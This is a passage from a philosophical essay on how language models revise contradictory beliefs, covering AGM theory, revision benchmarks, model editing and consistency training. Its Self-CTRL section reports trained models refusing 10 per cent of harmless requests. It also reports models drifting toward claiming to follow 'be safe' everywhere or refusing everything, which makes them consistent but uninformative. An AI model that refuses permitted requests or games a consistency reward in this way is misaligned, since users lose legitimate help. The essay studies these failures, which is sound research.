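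Suppose the whale believer infers from her first two beliefs that whales have hair. She now has four beliefs and a more obvious contradiction. She might then conclude that she ought to stop believing that whales have no hair, but this gives her a fifth belief and leaves the other four in place.

Broome thinks that automatic processes normally prevent people from having contradictory beliefs. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that reasoning can trigger these processes. For example, someone who believes that whales are hairless might remember that she got the idea from a photograph, and work out that the photograph couldn't have shown a few bristles. Her belief then loses its basis and may disappear. A belief may also fade because it conflicts with a newer one, or disappear when she consciously forms the opposite belief.

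As Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge, the difficulty goes away if reasoning can end in giving something up. Most of us would say that the woman with the photograph reasoned her way out of her belief, and wouldn't care which part of the process was automatic. But Dietrich and colleagues' model describes well how a language model reasons in writing. Unless the surrounding software cuts or summarises the text, a language model that has written "whales have no hair" can only add that this was wrong. The first sentence may still affect its answers, depending on how the network processes the whole text, so a written retraction doesn't show that the language model has revised anything.

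### The AGM theory of belief revision

AGM, the leading formal theory of how to revise beliefs, allows for removing them. It is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, AGM and the work that grew out of it still form the core of the subject.

AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes three ways to change this set. Expansion adds a sentence without regard to consistency. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the remaining ones no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence and keeps the set consistent, for example by first removing whatever contradicts the new sentence.

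Suppose a woman believes that all mammals have hair, that whales are mammals and therefore that whales have hair. She also believes that ducks lay eggs. A marine biologist convinces her that whales have no hair. AGM's rules for revision, which philosophers call postulates, then apply as follows:

- Success: she must believe that whales have no hair.
- Consistency: she must stop believing that they do, so she has to give up at least one of her two premises.
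- Minimal change: she should not give up more than she needs to. She should keep one of the premises if she can, and her belief about ducks.

The postulates don't determine which premise she should give up. AGM theorists usually add a ranking of how firmly each belief is entrenched, and the less entrenched belief is given up first. If she has a biology textbook that classes whales as mammals and only a vague memory that all mammals have hair, she should conclude that some mammals are hairless.

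Success, which requires the revised beliefs to include the new claim, is the most doubtful of the postulates. It is reasonable only once someone has decided that the new claim deserves acceptance. Sokol and colleagues' models satisfied it when they accepted that the Earth is flat.

AGM is also little help to someone who already holds all three whale claims. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so her belief set would contain them all and would no longer show which ones she originally believed. Later theorists, such as Sven Ove Hansson, studied sets that contain only a person's explicit beliefs. These sets can be inconsistent without containing every sentence, so removing a sentence can repair them. They also better match a model's context or notes, which contain a limited number of sentences.

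### How well models revise

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests language models against these postulates in 2,400 artificial reasoning problems of controlled difficulty. The seven models tested, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradicting it. But they systematically broke two other postulates, inclusion and preservation, which the benchmark describes as minimal change and the stability of unrelated beliefs. A model that learns there is a whale in the bay breaks inclusion if it also concludes that the whale is ill, and preservation if it stops believing that ducks lay eggs.

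In their standard form, these two postulates impose no constraint when the new claim contradicts an old belief. The woman who learned that whales have no hair could forget everything else she knew and still satisfy both. So a full test of minimal change must also check which beliefs remain after a conflict.

The benchmark also tests what happens when information arrives in several stages. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further postulates for such cases. One implies that a person who hears that the whale in the bay is a humpback, and then that it is a grey whale, should end up with the same beliefs as if she had heard only the second report. The models often kept using information that a later message had withdrawn, and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Models trained to reason were better than ordinary chat models at a single revision, but got worse faster as revisions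 accumulated.

If revision in a conversation consists of adding text, we would expect withdrawn claims to persist. After five corrections, the context contains five discarded claims, and the model has to work out which sentences still hold each time it answers. That doesn't explain why it drops unrelated beliefs. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, so their results may understate what current models can do, but the distinction between one revision and a series of them remains important. Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona designed another test in *ReviseQA* because models that do well on fixed logical problems may not cope when someone retracts a premise several turns into a conversation.

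### Three places to make the change

A correction to what a model says about whales can go into the current conversation, into notes that later runs read, or into the weights.

| Where | Who makes the change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The model, often because a user has pointed out the conflict | Until the conversation ends |
| Stored notes | The agent during one of its runs, or a person who edits the file | Until someone changes the note |
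| The weights | Developers, by editing or further training | Until developers change the weights again |

When a model withdraws a claim in one conversation, it is still just as likely to make that claim to the next user. If it answers "no" 60 per cent of the time when asked whether whales have hair, it will go on doing so after apologising to one user for the mistake.

An agent can delete a sentence from its notes, which it normally can't do in a conversation. If its notes record both that a patient is allergic to penicillin and that she has no allergies, it can check her chart and remove the false entry so that it doesn't mislead a later run. But editing the notes doesn't change what the model has learned. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) mention a proposal to update the documents that models consult instead of the models themselves. Its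 proponents recognise that the documents may then conflict with the weights. If an agent's notes record that whales have hair but its weights favour the opposite answer, the agent has to resolve that conflict on every run, and it will fail if it doesn't open the right note.

### Editing the weights

Developers have to change the network to make a correction last without notes. In model editing, they adjust the weights slightly so that the model gives a new answer to a particular prompt. Hase and colleagues argue that this is an attempt at belief revision and inherits its unsolved problems. For example, if an edit makes a model accept that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, the new claim doesn't determine whether they are both American, both Canadian or both something else. Similarly, an edit that makes a model deny that all mammals have hair doesn't determine which mammals lack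 it.

A typical edit also consists only of a prompt and an answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London". A person who heard that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said it and whether they were joking. The edit supplies no source or argument, so the model has nothing to weigh.

Even the strength of the new belief is unclear, because a model's token probabilities can differ from the confidence it expresses. After an edit raises the probability of an answer from 0.8 to 0.95, the model may still write that it is 80 per cent sure.

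Hase and colleagues tested editing on the network they had trained from scratch for their study of incoherent text. It had 83 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from 204 million tokens of partly artificial statements about people and places. In this text, a person's place of study made certain occupations more likely. They also fitted a statistical model to the same text to calculate the probabilities an ideal Bayesian believer would have before and after learning a new fact. This let them compare the edited network with that believer in 5,000 cases.

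After the edits, the network was 100 per cent accurate on the sentences they targeted. Some of the edits should also have changed the most likely answer to a further question about the same person, but the network answered only 1 per cent of those questions correctly. In one case, it accepted that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. In this artificial world, that should have made her more likely to be a politician than a Hollywood producer, but the network didn't make that inference. It also didn't come to accept the statement that the edited sentence was true.

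The network's small size limits what we can conclude from this. It didn't seem to have learned what "not" and "or" mean, and its probabilities were incoherent before anyone edited it. Hase and colleagues allow that a larger model might do better. But they also argue more generally that a few steps of further training are unlikely to trigger a learned ability to revise, because neither pre-training nor human feedback requires a model to absorb new facts over time. An edit that only changes an answer can therefore create an inconsistency. For example, developers might correct a model so that it says whales have hair, while it still says that a whale's skin is completely bare.

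### Whether norms for updating apply

Some rational requirements also govern how an agent's beliefs change. The best known is that people should update their credences by Bayes' theorem when they get new evidence. Hofweber and colleagues think this requirement doesn't yet apply to language models, even those whose beliefs have to be consistent. One reason is that editing and fine-tuning are changes other people make to the model. If a surgeon could give a patient a new belief by operating on her brain, the patient would not have responded to evidence, well or badly.

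Hofweber and colleagues' other reason is that it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. People get evidence by perceiving the world or communicating with others. Language models don't perceive anything. Hofweber and colleagues add that training on pictures wouldn't be enough, since learning from comic books would give a model no more contact with the world than it had before.

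The surgical comparison fits the edits to the Coates network well, but it fits fine-tuning less well. Hase and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krasheninnikov and others in which models, during fine-tuning, sometimes learned more from data that had helped predict later data. Somebody else still starts the change in such a model, but how far the model changes depends partly on how reliable the source has been.

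It is hard to maintain that models have no evidence during a conversation. Suppose an agent writes a program, asserts that it works, runs it, reads an error message and concludes that the program has a bug. The message depends on what the program did, as a thermometer reading depends on the temperature. Users also tell chatbots things, such as the names of their dogs. If being told something gives people evidence, we need a reason to deny that it gives a chatbot evidence too. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) assumes that each turn of a conversation supplies evidence, and that acting rationally requires a model to update its beliefs as the turns accumulate.

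Anyone who accepts that fine-tuned models have beliefs should accept that norms for updating can apply within a conversation. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, how likely a model is to assent to a claim determines its credence in that claim. If the agent would probably have assented to "the program works" before the error message and would probably dissent afterwards, its credence has changed because of something that bears on the truth. A defender of Hofweber and colleagues could reply that nothing gets updated, because the network just computes a new prediction from a longer text, but on their account a change in the likelihood of assent is enough for a change in credence. Norms for updating still don't apply when developers change the weights without giving the model any evidence.

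### Building resolution in

Researchers have tried to make models, or systems built around them, resolve their own conflicts. In 2022 Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson trained small models on texts by individually consistent artificial authors. The models' judgement about a sentence tended to follow the share of authors who asserted it, so the models became inconsistent in the same way as the committee that voted on the whale in the bay. Betz and Richardson then repeatedly trained the models on their own output, which reduced the contradictions until each model settled on a fairly stable set of judgements. They compared the result to reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Because the artificial world was very simple, they showed that such a process was possible but not that it would succeed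 on ordinary text.

REFLEX, a system Nora Kassner and colleagues presented in 2023, did not change a language model's weights. Given a question, it prompted the model for statements that would support each possible answer and for its confidence in each statement. It then built a belief graph of which statements support or exclude others. A separate program searched for the changes that would make the graph consistent at the lowest total penalty, where overturning a statement carries a larger penalty if the model is more confident of it. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 that all mammals have hair, 0.98 that whales are mammals and 0.6 that whales have no hair. The program would overturn the claim that whales have no hair.

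REFLEX improved consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing overall accuracy. It resembles AGM, with confidence in place of entrenchment, and it fails when the model's confidence doesn't match how well supported a claim is. If a popular error had left the model 99 per cent confident that whales are hairless, the program would have overturned a true claim instead. The repair also didn't change the model, so the program had to start again with the next question.

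More recent work trains consistency into the weights. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains models to behave as they say they do. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, said it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, but in a separate conversation it agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Ordinary training doesn't detect such inconsistencies because it scores each answer separately.

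The method samples a statement of the model's rule in one context and a response to a relevant request in another. Judges score how well the two agree, and training raises the probability of outputs that score well. Developers can apply the reward to the stated rule, to the response, or to both in any proportion. Under the wide-scope requirement, an agent can resolve a conflict between the rule and the response by giving up either one, but with this method the developers make that choice.

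When Pres and colleagues trained only a model's stated rules, the rules became much better guides to its behaviour. They had another model read each rule and write requests that the first model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The first model refused 36 per cent of these requests before training and 92 per cent afterwards. When they trained only the model's responses, attempts to extract harmful content succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, down from 15 per cent, but the model refused 10 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. When they trained both, attempts to extract harmful content succeeded 3.5 per cent of the time.

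It is less clear how much of the gain in behaviour came from consistency. Pres and colleagues also trained a comparison model using judges who saw its responses but no stated rule. On the test with newly written requests, it did slightly better than the model trained to match its responses to its rules. The gain in the rules is easier to credit to consistency. In a simpler experiment, they taught a model to imitate flips of biased coins and then rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own flips. On coins it had not practised describing, the fit between the stated biases and its behaviour rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect.

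A model can also become consistent in useless ways. A model that claims to refuse everything, and does, is fully consistent. Pres and colleagues found that naively trained models tended to report following the principle "be safe" in every situation, a, principle that no behaviour clearly contradicts. The researchers had to add rewards for engaging with requests and ask for rules that named specific conditions.

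Dragonevskiy had the same problem when training models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to avoid Dutch books. An opponent looked for bets that exploited differences between a model's credences in a claim and its negation, or in the same claim put in different formats, and the training penalised the model for its guaranteed losses. Losses from bets on a claim and its negation fell by a factor of about 100, but half the runs ended with credences that carried no useful information. For example, a model with a credence of 0.5 in everything can't be exploited by bets on a claim and its negation. Adding a training term that rewarded accurate confidence prevented this in the small models, but the 7-billion-parameter model became almost certain of most answers, which accounted for part of its apparent coherence. The training did not reduce factual errors.

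Kolodny and Kiesewetter would predict these failures. If consistency is only a by-product of following the evidence, a model can earn a reward for consistency alone without following any evidence. The successful versions all needed some other reward to keep the answers informative.

### Whether the duty falls on the developer

Dietrich and colleagues point out that telling people to be rational seems to assume that they can become so. In one sense, a language model can. If it withdraws one of its inconsistent claims about whales and reasons from the others for the rest of the conversation, it has done what consistency requires. But it can't make the correction last beyond that conversation without notes.

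A comparable case is a woman who can't form new memories. On Monday she notices that she holds all three whale claims and gives up the belief that whales have no hair. By Tuesday she has forgotten this and believes it again. She was still required to resolve the conflict on Monday, even though the repair would be temporary, and on Tuesday she is required to resolve it again if she is in a position to notice it. But it would be wrong to call her stubborn. If she keeps a diary, she can do more, and failing to write the correction down would be a separate fault.

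The requirement can bind a language model in the same way if the model meets the other conditions. An agent that exists only in one conversation has to resolve the conflicts it can find there. An agent that keeps notes should record any correction it will need again. If the weights count as the agent, it is worse off than the woman, because it cannot change its lasting beliefs while people are using it. One could still say that it falls short of consistency, as Frege did on the strict view, but its inability to change is as good an excuse as his.

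Developers can make the change, but the rational requirement doesn't pass to them. Hase and colleagues come close to saying that it does when they suggest that if language models are like databases, any inconsistencies in them are our own fault. But a developer who knows that whales have hair doesn't become irrational when her model sometimes outputs that they don't, since her own beliefs may still be consistent. She does have a duty to the people who rely on the model, like the duty of a publisher whose encyclopedia contains contradictions. She can weigh this duty against the cost of retraining, and she can partly meet it by warning users or by making the model decline to answer, though neither would make the model's beliefs consistent. Since she often decides which of two conflicting outputs training will change, she also has to choose the right one.

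The model's obligation and its developer's can hold at once. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives a nurse a dose that conflicts with the child's weight, and corrects it when she points this out. The chatbot has resolved the inconsistency in that conversation. But if it gives other nurses the same wrong dose for the next month, and the developer has read their complaints and changed nothing, the developer has failed in her duty to the patients, even if every conversation ended with the right dose.
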